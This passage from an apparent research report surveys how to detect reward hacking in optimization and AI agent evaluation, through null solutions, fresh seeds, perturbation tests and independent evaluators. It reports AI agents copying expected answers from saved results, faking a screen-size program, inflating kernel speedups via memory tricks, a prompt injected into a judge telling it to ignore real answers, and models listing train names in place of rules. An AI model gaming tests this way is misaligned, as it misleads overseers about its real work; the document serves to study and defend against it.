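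They did better by accepting candidates after one run and then re-scoring the whole grid once every generation. Each solution's score becomes a running average, so a solution that got in by luck soon loses its place. On a four-legged robot, the hardest of the four tasks, this method and a close variant beat all the others. On the other three, the best method kept several solutions per cell and let new candidates replace any of them, which also stops a lucky score from lasting.

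### Research agents that picked the wrong model

An agent on MLE-bench writes and tests many programs, then submits the one with the best validation score. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) followed one such agent for 24 hours. Its validation score kept improving, but its score on the real test levelled off and fell slightly.

When they then chose each agent's final program by its test score, the share of competitions in which the agent won a medal rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. For two of the agents, this closed the entire gap to a search that had used test scores throughout, so those agents had already found good programs but submitted the wrong ones. Taking the best of the three programs with the highest validation scores recovered much of the gain, so a shortlist would have helped.

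However, these figures overstate what a better choice could achieve. Picking the program with the highest test score favors programs that scored well partly by luck, so part of the 9 to 13 points comes from the optimizer's curse on the test set.

Toledo and colleagues called the problem overfitting, meaning the search had adapted to quirks of the validation data. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper by several of the same researchers and others, attributes it to noisy scoring instead. In the older set-up, each agent reported its own score on validation data it had split off itself, so a program could win because its split was easy. In *AIRA2*, the researchers split the labelled data once: 80% for training, 10% for scoring during the search and 10% for choosing the final program. Separate software does the scoring, and agents see their scores on the 10% used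 during the search but never the answers.

They tested this on 30 of the competitions and measured where each agent would have placed on the human leaderboard. With the old scoring, the average agent beat about 57% of entrants after 24 hours and 56% after 72 hours. With the new scoring, it beat 72% after 24 hours and 76% after 72 hours. (The paper's text gives the gains as 13.0 and 18.4 points, but its results table implies 15.0 and 19.7.) Choosing by test score would have added about 4 more points.

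Little of this gain seems to come from the untouched final 10%. Choosing the final program on the data that had guided the search worked almost as well, and test results kept improving either way. Reusing that data for 72 hours did little harm here, though Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that it might with more computing power. Scoring every program on the same questions probably mattered more, because an easy question then raises every score and mostly cancels out of the comparison. The same method works for re-scoring a shortlist, as long as the seeds are new and every candidate gets the same ones.

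The agent also adds noise, since it may do well on one attempt and badly on the next. The *MLE-bench* instructions recommend at least three complete runs, reported as an average with its standard error. Repeated runs test whether the agent is reliably good, whereas re-scoring tests whether one particular program is. With only three runs, the standard error is a rough estimate.

### Flaws that repeat

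Fresh samples expose both lucky scores and exploits that depend on particular samples. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) notes that KernelBench times each kernel on a fixed test input, so an agent can write one that is fast on that input but breaks or slows down on others. Testing the kernel on a new input can reveal this.

Fresh samples don't expose a flaw that is present in every run, like the one in Feldt's simulator. Hambardzumyan and colleagues saw another such flaw in the older set-up, where an agent's own scoring code sometimes had a bug that gave a perfect score on any split of the data. No later program could beat that score, so the search stopped making progress.

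A high score that holds up on fresh samples can make an exploit more likely than it was before. In the earlier example with breakthroughs, a score of 6 had a 43% chance of coming from an exploit. If a second run also gives about 6, luck becomes very unlikely, and the chance of an exploit rises to almost 50%, with a breakthrough equally likely. More runs would not tell the two apart, because both would keep scoring about 6, so researchers have to change the evaluation itself.

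## Testing the evaluator with solutions that should fail

Submitting null solutions is an easy way to find an evaluation's weaknesses before changing it. These solutions do no useful work and should score at or near the bottom. If one scores well, the evaluator has a flaw that an optimizer could use too.

GenProg, the program-repair system that once deleted the files containing the correct answers, produced two other exploits that this test would have caught. Lehman and colleagues report that MIT Lincoln Labs ran it on a faulty sorting program and tested whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg changed the program to always return an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. In another project, researchers limited how much processor time a candidate program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time.

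Submitting an empty list by hand would have exposed the sorting flaw in seconds. A fixed list such as 1, 2, 3 also passes the order test, so rejecting empty output isn't enough. The evaluator also has to check that the output contains the same numbers as the input, because only a correctly sorted list passes both tests. A program that returns its input unchanged, for example, has the right numbers but usually fails the order test.

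### A working set

| Null solution | What a good score suggests |
|---|---|
| Empty output | The evaluator counts errors, and a missing answer has none |
| Constant output | The right answer hardly depends on the question |
| Random actions | Guessing is enough |
| Doing nothing | The starting state already counts as success |
| A copy of the input | The evaluator rewards material that the task itself supplied |
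| Any answer to a task that nobody can pass honestly | The answers have leaked, or the solution can change its own score |

A null solution can legitimately score above zero. Random guessing on four-option questions averages 25%, for example, so researchers should work out each null solution's expected score before submitting it.

A model that gives the same answer in every case can score surprisingly well. F1, a common measure for yes-or-no classification, is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of "yes" answers that are right and R is the share of true "yes" cases found. If half the cases are unsafe, a model that calls every case unsafe has P = 0.5 and R = 1, for an F1 of 0.67. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) applies such a baseline to R-Judge, which tests whether models can spot unsafe behavior by AI agents, and concludes that F1 alone doesn't show that a model can recognize both safe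 and unsafe cases.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes a language model that rated code from 1 to 5 and an optimizer that rewrote the model's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The model's replies then contained no ratings, so the software silently filled in a 3 every time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the optimizer promoted the placeholder as its best guide. If someone had first tested "always 3", they would have known that the original judge had a larger average error than a constant rating.

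### Agents that do nothing

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that does nothing on τ-bench Airline, where AI agents handle requests from airline customers. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to refuse them. The do-nothing agent, which returned only empty responses, passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%.

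The empty agent passes because ignoring a request and refusing it both leave the booking unchanged. GPT-4o scored below the empty agent's 38%, so it must have failed some tasks that the empty agent passes. Requiring the agent to explain its refusal could fix the benchmark, as could reporting scores separately for the tasks that can be completed.

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found flaws in how seven of them check for success. On one, SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without completing any task. They also warn about test inputs that have no effect on the output. For example, the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so a program that outputs only zeros passes if every test input is negative.

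More recent audits have found similar problems. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the team's agent scored 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld without solving a single task. Only some of these exploits were null solutions. According to the newsletter post *Every Major Agent Benchmark Just Got Hacked*, a bare pair of braces passed all 890 tasks of FieldWorkArena because the scoring code never used the correct answers. On SWE-bench Verified, the team used a ten-line file that made the test software report all 500 tasks as solved. Submitting blank answers wouldn't have revealed this flaw, because writing that file requires knowledge of the test software.

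### Judges that reject one worthless answer and accept another

When the evaluator is a language model, the wording of a null solution can strongly affect its score. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge model compares two answers to each of 805 instructions, one from the model under test and one from a reference model. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted "null models" that gave the same answer to every instruction. Plain attempts at persuasion, such as an answer claiming to meet every criterion, won less than 1% of the comparisons.

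Zheng and colleagues then wrote an answer that imitated the layout of the judge's own prompt. It included an instruction to ignore the real answers, then a fake instruction to output nothing, followed by two empty answers. Because these were identical, the judge tended to pick the one listed first, which carried the null model's label. This answer had a win rate of 76.8% after the benchmark's adjustment for length. An automated search for a better opening raised it to 86.5%, while the best verified real model had 57.5%. Neither the writing nor the search used the benchmark's own instructions.

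The judge was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so these win rates are weak evidence about current judges. But a researcher who had stopped after the plain attempts would have concluded this judge was robust.

Some newer judges accept even null solutions. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, gave seven judges 14 worthless answers to each of 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model released in 2026, accepted a single opening brace on 84.7% of the problems, but accepted the words "Thought process:" on only 3.2%. Another judge, xVerify, accepted each of the 14 answers on at most 0.4% of the problems.

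A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of such flaws. One judge was 97.9% accurate but accepted the brace on 63% of problems. The model it was trained from was 93.3% accurate and accepted the brace on only 13%.

### What the result means for a particular winner

The winner may be genuine even if a null solution scores well, because the optimizer may never have found the evaluator's flaw. Lyu and colleagues trained a small language model by reinforcement learning against these judges. The original model gave a worthless answer of the kinds they studied only 19 times in 174,760 responses, and over 300 training steps it didn't exploit the judges it faced. To study exploits, the researchers had to add the worthless answers to the model's earlier training data.

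They could then predict which flaw the model would exploit first:

rewarded responses per step = responses per step × how often the model gives the answer × how often the judge accepts it

In all 12 main runs where the model exploited the judge, it started with the answer for which this product was highest. It started with the answer the judge accepted most often in only 6 of them. The model was small and the answers were planted, so the exact figures may not hold for other systems. But an optimizer has to find a flaw before it can use it, so how often it tries an answer should matter in those systems too.

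A researcher can test whether a winner depends on a flaw by fixing the flaw and scoring the winner again. On a benchmark like τ-bench, checking the winner's score on the tasks that the empty agent fails may be enough.

An evaluator that passes every null test may still have a fault that the winning solution exploits. Feldt's faulty simulator would probably have given a bad score to a controller that never braked, since the aircraft would have run past the 335-metre limit. The fault appeared only when a controller produced particular numbers, which he had no reason to try.

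A pass is more reassuring when the null tests would catch more exploits. In the earlier example with breakthroughs, a score of 6 had a 43% chance of coming from an exploit. A pass lowers this to 27% if the null tests expose half of the flaws that exploits depend on, but only to 40% if they expose a tenth. A tenth may be more realistic for a long search, because people fix the obvious flaws and the optimizer then tries thousands of things that nobody thought of.

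Null solutions also test only part of a benchmark. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) sorts audits into those that check the task files and scoring code, those that compare verdicts with outcomes, and those that compare an agent's claims with the record of what it did. It notes that a score also depends on the tools the benchmark gives the agent.

### A case that nobody can pass

A null test that no honest solution should pass can catch an exploit even when nobody knows how the exploit works. Wahi came across this kind of test by accident while testing an agent that reviewed commercial contracts. One of the 47 test cases had been written incorrectly. To pass it, the agent had to flag the full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, which no honest reading of the contract would suggest.

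In early runs, the agent could open files, and its folder contained saved results from earlier evaluations. It listed the folder, opened the results, found the expected answer for the case it was working on, and copied it word for word. These runs passed all 47 cases, including the one about the full stop. Wahi then deleted the saved results, removed the file tools and ran the same agent again. It passed 32 of the 47 cases (68.1%).

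Copying may not explain the whole 32-point gap, because in the clean run the agent also lost tools that it may have used honestly. In tool-free runs, Wahi found four cases that timed out because the instructions still told the agent to read a file. The pass on the impossible case is better evidence, since the agent could not have passed it honestly.

Passing an impossible case is also better evidence of an exploit than a perfect score. Across six suites, every run with access to the saved results scored 100%, while the clean scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%. The suite with the 88.9% score had only nine cases, and an honest agent with that chance on each case would get all nine right about 35% of the time. With a 68.1% chance on each of 47 cases, a perfect score would happen about once in 70 million attempts. Both estimates assume that the cases are independent and equally hard, which isn't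 necessary when an agent passes an impossible case.

Wahi now recommends planting one impossible case in each suite and investigating any run that passes it. An exploit could evade this check by failing the planted case, though Wahi hasn't seen this happen. The check also misses exploits that work without access to the answers. In the same project, an optimizer raised an agent's score for reasoning quality from 23.1% to 80.0% by filling the agent's explanations with vocabulary the judge scored highly, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

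An impossible case is also mislabeled, so an optimizer shouldn't learn from it. Another wrong label in Wahi's data marked a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions to match that label.

### Altered copies of correct solutions

Most null solutions look nothing like a real attempt, so an evaluator can reject them all and still accept wrong answers that are close to correct. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Gaia2*, a benchmark in which agents use simulated phone apps and a verifier compares their actions with a correct sequence. They altered correct sequences in ways that should either keep them correct or make them wrong, and checked that the verdict changed only when it should. For example, replying to the wrong email should turn a pass into a fail, while swapping two independent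 actions should not affect the verdict.

Froger and colleagues acknowledge that these checks "only catch anticipated behaviors". When they used an early version of the verifier to train an agent by reinforcement learning, the agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code. The code overwhelmed the language model that judged text, which accepted the messages even though they contained no useful information. The researchers stopped this by adding a style check.

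The researchers also compared the verifier with human labels on 450 real attempts. It agreed with 98% of the labels, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. When they gave a language model all the criteria and asked for a verdict, only 53% of the attempts it accepted were correct. The 450 attempts came from agents doing the tasks, so the 99% figure could fall if an optimizer searched against the verifier for a long time.

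### Automated attack and repair

Researchers can also use language models to look for flaws they wouldn't think of themselves. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, gave three leading models 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks and told them to pass without doing the work. The models couldn't see the scoring code but succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. A model passed it by replacing the program that reports screen sizes with a script that printed the three expected lines.

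Fixing one such flaw often leaves others open, so Zhong and colleagues automated the repairs as well. One agent attacks the evaluator, and a second patches whatever flaw the attack used. The patch takes effect only if a legitimate solution then passes. The cycle stops after ten rounds, or sooner if the attacker fails three times in a row. The attacker can read the scoring code, and tasks that share code also share repairs.

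Access to the code helped attackers find flaws they would otherwise have missed. KernelBench calculates speedup by dividing the reference program's run time by the new kernel's. One attacker found the reference program in memory and made it do extra work, which raised the reported speedup to 93,862 times. In 49 attempts without the code, no attacker found this trick.

The researchers used a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, to attack and repair the evaluators, then tested the repaired versions against stronger models without access to the code. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

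| Benchmark | Attack | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, using published exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without hints | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.7, without hints | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, using published exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without hints | 39% | 17% |

The KernelBench figures come from a single task, which the researchers treat as representative because all the tasks they hardened share the same scoring code. Terminal Bench has separate tests for each task, which probably explains why repair helped less there. After repair, more than a third of the attacks based on published exploits still worked.

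An evaluator that rejected everything would also reduce successful attacks to 0%, so the loop must check that a legitimate solution still passes. On Terminal Bench, an agent solved each task afresh after every patch. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues saved time by reusing one reference solution. Some patches blocked a standard way of compiling custom GPU code that the reference didn't use, so the evaluator would have wrongly rejected a legitimate kernel compiled that way.

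## Changing the evaluation and scoring again

Researchers can use a perturbation test to look for flaws that null solutions and fresh seeds miss. They change something that shouldn't matter to the intended objective, then score the same solution again. A genuine solution should keep most of its score, but an exploit that depended on what they changed may not.

### Running the test

The researcher starts by listing what the task-setter doesn't care about, such as the names of objects, the order in which items appear, or how finely a simulator divides time. Researchers should ideally write this list before studying the winning solution, because anyone who already has an opinion about the result can pick changes that will confirm it.

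Next, the researcher changes one thing at a time, so that a fall in the score has an obvious cause. A final run with everything changed together is also worthwhile, because a solution that can get the answer from either of two leaks will still score well when only one is removed.

Someone also has to check that each change has the intended effect. *Auditing Semantic and Relational Reliability in Open-Vocabulary Human-Object Interaction Evaluation* (2026) describes tests of software that scores descriptions of what people in photographs are doing. The researchers write two new versions of each of 600 correct descriptions, one reworded so that it should stay correct and one altered so that it should be wrong. They check every altered version by hand, because another person in the photograph may be doing the action it describes, which would make it correct.

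The last step is to put a trusted reference solution through the same change. Suppose the winner falls from 100 to 40, while the reference, an ordinary solution that everyone understands, falls from 80 to 72. The reference kept 90% of its score, so the change made the task slightly harder. If the winner had also kept 90%, it would have scored 90. The other 50 points seem to have depended on the thing that changed, and the winner is now worse than the reference. If the reference had fallen to 32 instead, both would have kept 40%, probably because the new task is much harder. The winner's original score of 100 should come from fresh seeds, since otherwise part of the fall is the optimizer's curse.

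A reference also protects against mistakes in the test. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) warns that bugs in perturbation-test software can produce the tests' conclusions without anyone noticing. For example, a program might rename the objects in a question but not in the answer key. Every solution would then fail, and a researcher who tested only the winner would call it an exploit.

### Trains with new names

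Some changes are so exact that no reference is needed. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a method called isomorphic perturbation testing. The researchers gave language models logic puzzles in which the model has to find a rule that explains why some trains go east and others west. In the paper's simplest illustration, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car".

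The usual check is whether an answer gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle. An answer that only lists the directions, such as "train0 goes east, train1 goes west", also passes, even though it contains no rule.

Helff and colleagues therefore check each answer twice, first on the original puzzle and then on a copy in which every train and car has a new name. Train0 becomes t1, for instance, but its car is still red. The red-car rule also works on the copy, because the two puzzles have the same logical structure. The list of trains fails because it doesn't include t1. If an answer passes the first check and fails the second, Helff and colleagues count it as a shortcut.

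Some of the shortcuts were plain lists of eastbound trains. Others looked like rules, such as "a train goes east if it has car0_1, or …, or car10_1", but named individual cars instead of trains. Someone skimming the answers could easily accept the second kind, but renaming exposes both kinds.

Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model in the study, took the shortcut on 368 of them. GPT-5 mini did so on 83 at its high reasoning setting (84 in the paper's text), 32 at medium and none at low. OLMo-3.1 32B, an open model, did so on 13, and GPT-5 on 4. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models never did.

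Most of the shortcuts occurred on the harder puzzles. The table covers the 250 hardest, and its last column is the sum of the other two columns, which is the result the original check alone would have given.

| Model | Passed both checks | Took the shortcut | Passed the original check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high setting | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |

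Without the renaming, the weakest of the three models would have come first.

Helff and colleagues blame the shortcuts on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model trains on problems that software can mark automatically. All the models that took shortcuts had this training, though this is presumed for OpenAI's models because OpenAI doesn't publish the details. But two OLMo-3 models that had it took no shortcuts, so it isn't sufficient to cause them. OLMo-3.1, which did take some shortcuts, had the same training as one of those two models, but for longer.

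The test should almost never reject a real rule, because a rule about colours and lengths can't depend on names. But it can miss exploits, because the copy keeps every car's colour and other properties. A long answer that describes each eastbound train by its particular cars would pass both checks without stating the pattern. Catching that would require testing the answer on new trains sorted by the same hidden rule.

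### Shuffled food and smaller time steps

The best change to make to an evaluation depends on the task. In one older exploit, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune's networks earned high scores without identifying food by relying on a strict alternation of food and poison. The order was never meant to matter, so randomising it is an obvious test, and Lehman and colleagues report that doing so solved the problem.

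Shuffling can remove most of an exploit's advantage but leave some of it. In the experiment published in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015), each network sees four items a day in random order, two of them nutritious and two poisonous. For any item, two of the other three that day are of the opposite kind, so within a day, guessing that the next item is the opposite of the last one is right two-thirds of the time.

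Ellefsen and colleagues also tested their main finding that networks perform better when evolution penalises them for having many connections. It held when they changed the number of years in a lifetime, the number of seasons and the number of foods. When they made the seasons two or four times as long, the advantage shrank but remained statistically significant. Real effects often weaken when conditions change, so a moderate loss is not a reason to suspect an exploit.

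The second exploit comes from work on soft robots made of small cubes that swell and shrink like muscle. In *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) scored such robots by how far they moved during ten of these cycles. According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cubes, and evolution then produced robots with only a few. Their lowest cubes sank into the ground between time steps, before the simulator could detect the collision. When the simulator pushed the cubes back out, the robots gained free energy and vibrated across the floor.

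Real ground has no time step, so a researcher can shorten the simulator's and run the robot again. A cube moving down at speed v can sink v × Δt into the ground during a step of length Δt. If the simulator pushes back like a spring of stiffness k, the free energy per bounce is at most

½ × k × (v × Δt)²

Halving the time step cuts this to a quarter, and halving the step again cuts it to a sixteenth. The speed of a vibrating robot should therefore keep falling as the steps get shorter, while the speed of a robot with a real gait should settle at a value above zero. This is better evidence than a video, because one of the common gaits Cheney and colleagues list, the "Jitter", has the robot bounce its back section up and down, which might look much like the exploit.

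The researchers fixed the simulator by changing how it calculated the time step, adding damping at the ground, and raising the minimum size of the robots.

### How large a change to make

A change to the evaluation has to be large enough to make an exploit fail but small enough that a genuine discovery still passes. Some of the best evidence on how large the change should be comes from robotics, where researchers can test the solution on a real robot.

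Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot called the Khepera, using a simulator built from measurements of the real robot. They ran evolution with no noise in the simulated sensors and motors, with the amount they had measured, and with twice that amount. At each noise level, they did five runs on avoiding obstacles and five on driving towards a lamp. They then loaded the controllers into the real robot and scored how closely its behavior matched the simulation, out of ten. For obstacle avoidance, the average scores were 6.2 with no noise, 8.0 with the measured amount and 6.8 with double. For the lamp, they were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4. The scores are subjective and come from a few runs, but on both tasks the match was closest with the measured amount of noise.

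One controller that had evolved without noise circled the simulated room forever by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot never turns by exactly the same amount twice, so it drifted off this path. It then hit things because its controller did not use the sensors on one side. Adding a realistic amount of noise to the simulation would have exposed this weakness.

Adding too much noise to a simulation is the opposite mistake, and it is easier to overlook. A controller that had evolved with double noise drove almost perfectly to the simulated lamp, but on the real robot it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed away. It used one light sensor on each side, and when the robot faced the lamp, both readings were slightly too weak to drive the wheels forward. In the simulation, the extra noise kept pushing the readings over the threshold. This controller would probably have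 passed a test that only adds noise, so researchers should also try removing noise.

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, drew a more general rule from these failures. A controller can rely on noise that stays at the same level in every trial, so the simulation has to differ from one trial to the next. Features with no basis in reality should vary so widely that a successful controller has to ignore them. Features that the simulator models roughly should vary by about as much as the model is likely to be wrong.

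Jakobi tested this with a deliberately crude simulation of a T-shaped maze, made of two straight corridors. When the simulated robot reached the end of one, the program moved it to the middle of the other. This put a solid wall behind the robot where a real maze has an opening, so Jakobi made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall arbitrary and changed them between trials. He also varied the corridors' width from 13 to 23 centimetres, and shifted the wheel speeds by up to 1 centimetre a second because his model of the wheels was only approximate. The Khepera robot had to turn towards the side on which it had passed a light, and it did so in all 60 trials in a real maze.

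### Good solutions that fail and exploits that pass

A solution can be genuine and still work only in a narrow range of conditions. Jakobi describes earlier controllers that colleagues at Sussex evolved for a camera-equipped robot, which had to approach a white triangle and not a white square. The controllers were evolved on the real robot, so they had no simulator to exploit. They were about 80% reliable under the right lighting, but failed if somebody opened the laboratory's blinds. Adrian Thompson's circuit was similarly sensitive to temperature.

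A perturbation test that changed the lighting would have flagged those controllers. Whether that is a false alarm depends on where the robot has to work. In a room with fixed lighting, the controllers did what their designers wanted, and failing the test only means that they wouldn't work under different lighting. Comparing them with a reference solution can be misleading here, because a trusted, general-purpose method usually handles change better than a method tuned to one set of conditions.

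Researchers can sometimes separate a specialised solution from an exploit by letting the search continue for a while under the changed conditions. A sound method can often adapt, whereas an exploit stops working once the change removes the flaw it relied on, and leaves the search nothing useful to improve. But failure to adapt isn't proof of an exploit. When Jakobi tried the earlier type of controller in a simulation with varied lighting, repeated runs failed to produce a reliable one, and he concluded that this type of network probably couldn't be robust enough. A different type succeeded in 195 of 200 trials on the real robot, under lamps that flickered at different rates.

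Exploits can also survive every change a researcher tries. GenProg's sorting program returned an empty list, which is never out of order, so testing it on new numbers would not have exposed the exploit. A finer time step or a new random seed would not have stopped Sims's tall creatures from covering ground by falling over. In both cases, the scoring rule rewarded the wrong thing, so the researcher would have had to change the rule itself.

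How informative a result is therefore depends on how often each type of solution fails. In the earlier example with breakthroughs, a score of 6 that held up on a second run was about equally likely to come from an exploit or a breakthrough. Suppose a particular change breaks 80% of exploits and 10% of breakthroughs. Failing the test then raises the chance of an exploit to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%, and passing lowers it to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or 18%. In a field where 40% of breakthroughs are too specialised to survive the change, the two figures are 67% and 25%, so the test is much less informative.

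Running many tests also creates false alarms. If a breakthrough has an independent 10% chance of failing each of ten tests, it has a 65% chance of failing at least one.

### When the search can see the test

All this assumes that the optimizer had no chance to adapt to the test. That assumption failed when Charles Ofria studied how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate, evolve to withstand frequent harmful mutations. Some mutations let an organism copy itself faster, which would have confused the results, so he tried to remove them. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

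Copying rates stayed constant for a while, as Ofria expected, and then started to rise. Lehman and colleagues report that he had been using the same inputs in every test. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test while copying quickly everywhere else.

He then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but copying rates kept improving. The organisms sped up their copying by performing certain tasks, and now they performed those tasks only some of the time, at random.

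A rough model shows why that works. If an organism performs a task with probability p, it gets through one test undetected with probability 1 − p, then benefits from the task a fraction p of the time. The product, p × (1 − p), is highest when p is one half, the value Lehman and colleagues use as their example. Testing each mutant k times changes the product to p × (1 − p)^k. With ten tests, the maximum falls from 0.25 to about 0.035. Some mutants could still get through, because evolution produces a great many of them.

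Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test. He tracked copying rates along each family line in the normal environment and removed any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. Organisms could no longer pass by behaving differently under test, because the system measured their copying where speed gave them an advantage.

The same problem can affect statistical corrections. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) argues that when an automated search for strategies includes a correction for lucky results, the search can optimise against that correction.

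Researchers can still use perturbations during a search, as Jakobi did, but then they need another way to judge the result. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the train puzzles for about 500 steps. One copy earned rewards from the original check. From about step 250, it scored increasingly higher on that check than on the renamed puzzles, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The other copy earned rewards only for answers that worked on renamed puzzles, and its gap stayed near zero.

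This is good evidence that the renaming removed the incentive to list names, but weaker evidence that the second model learned to find rules, because an answer that described every eastbound train car by car would have raised both scores equally. Jakobi's evidence was stronger because he judged his controllers on real robots that were not used in the search. A researcher without a real robot can get some of the same protection by keeping a few changes to the evaluation out of the search and using them only to test the final winner.

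## Scoring on an independently built evaluator

An independent evaluator is a second evaluator, built separately, that the optimizer never searches against. An exploit that depends on the first evaluator's flaws will often fail on the second, while a genuine discovery should still score well. This test can catch exploits that are missed by changing the first evaluator's names, seeds or time steps, because those changes leave most of its code, and any flaws in that code, in place.

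The second evaluator may be another simulator or a rewritten test program. For a mathematical result, it can be a calculation in exact arithmetic or a formal proof that software checks step by step.

Feldt's brake controllers show that a second simulator can catch an exploit only by chance. If the controllers returned not-a-number, as he recalled, a second simulator with the rule "add a penalty if the force exceeds 360 kilonewtons" would also have missed the exploit, while one with the rule "no penalty if the force is at most 360 kilonewtons, otherwise add one" would have caught it. The two rules give the same result for every ordinary number, and a programmer could write either without considering the difference.

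### Kernels that reused the reference answer

In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer. Language models translated programs written with the machine-learning library PyTorch into GPU kernels, and an evolutionary search then optimized them for speed. Sakana AI reported improvements on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times and speedups of at least 50 times for some operations. It advertised gains of 10 to 100 times on common operations, according to Gareth Halfacree's article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

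Halfacree also reports that Sakana had already thrown out some early results because the system had cheated by reusing answers from an earlier PyTorch run. But after the announcement, outside analysts failed to verify the speedups, and the company admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. It apologised and promised a revision.

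The do-nothing kernels that the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab saw pass KernelBench used this kind of exploit. In outline, it works like this:

1. The checker runs the reference program, which writes the right answer into the chip's memory.
2. The software marks that memory as free but doesn't erase it.
3. The new kernel requests space for its own answer and gets the same piece of memory.
4. The kernel does nothing, and the checker finds the right answer there.

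A kernel that does nothing is also very fast, so it scores well on speed as well as correctness.

Running the new kernel before the reference exposes this exploit, because the memory doesn't yet contain an answer. Filling the memory with junk before each run works too. An independently written checker would help only if it happened to do something similar, and a second programmer could easily run the reference first too, because that order is a natural choice.

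### The revised benchmark

Sakana's revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports an average speedup of 3.13 times from its search on 200 KernelBench tasks. Excluding tasks with flaws that a kernel could exploit lowered the average to 1.49 times.

The two "cheating" kernels they print don't reuse memory. One multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. This only scales each row, so each entry of the answer needs one multiplication. The kernel ran 51 times as fast as the reference program, which didn't take advantage of this. The kernel does the calculation legitimately, and anyone whose software contained the slow version would benefit from it. The speedup is misleading only as a measure of how good the system is at writing kernels. In February, the company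 had presented a speedup of about 57 times on diagonal matrices as one of its biggest gains.

The other kernel was 124 times faster than the reference. Its task reduces the data at each position to a single number and then applies softmax. Softmax outputs add up to 1, so when there is only one output, it is always 1. The kernel writes 1 at every position. Its code still contains the loops for the full calculation, but nothing uses their result.

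A second checker would probably pass both kernels, because their answers are correct. Lange and colleagues found the problem by examining the tasks. They excluded more than 80 of the 200, most of them only because a language model had judged the reference program inefficient. The speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks, and some of the lost speedup may have been legitimate.

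Their new benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel on several input sizes and starting states and times it in more than one way. It also covers the backward pass, the part of training that computes how to adjust a model. The best kernels were up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch on the forward pass. On input sizes that the search hadn't used, kernels for two simple operations lost some of their advantage, while one for a more complex neural network block kept it. This evaluator is much better than the first one, but the same company built both it and the optimizer.

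Other researchers have screened Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* reviewed the kernels listed as correct, starting with the fastest, and selected the first that showed neither an exploit nor a mere call to PyTorch. The researchers read the kernels without running them and kept Sakana's reported speedups, so they could have missed errors in the original timing.

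### Faster alone but not in training

A second evaluator can also measure something closer to what the task-setter wanted. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper by researchers at Weco AI, used one on 43 KernelBench tasks. During the search, agents saw how much faster each kernel was than the reference when run alone. The researchers then put the kernel into a full model and measured how fast the model trained. They counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel beat the reference when run alone but training failed or was no faster.

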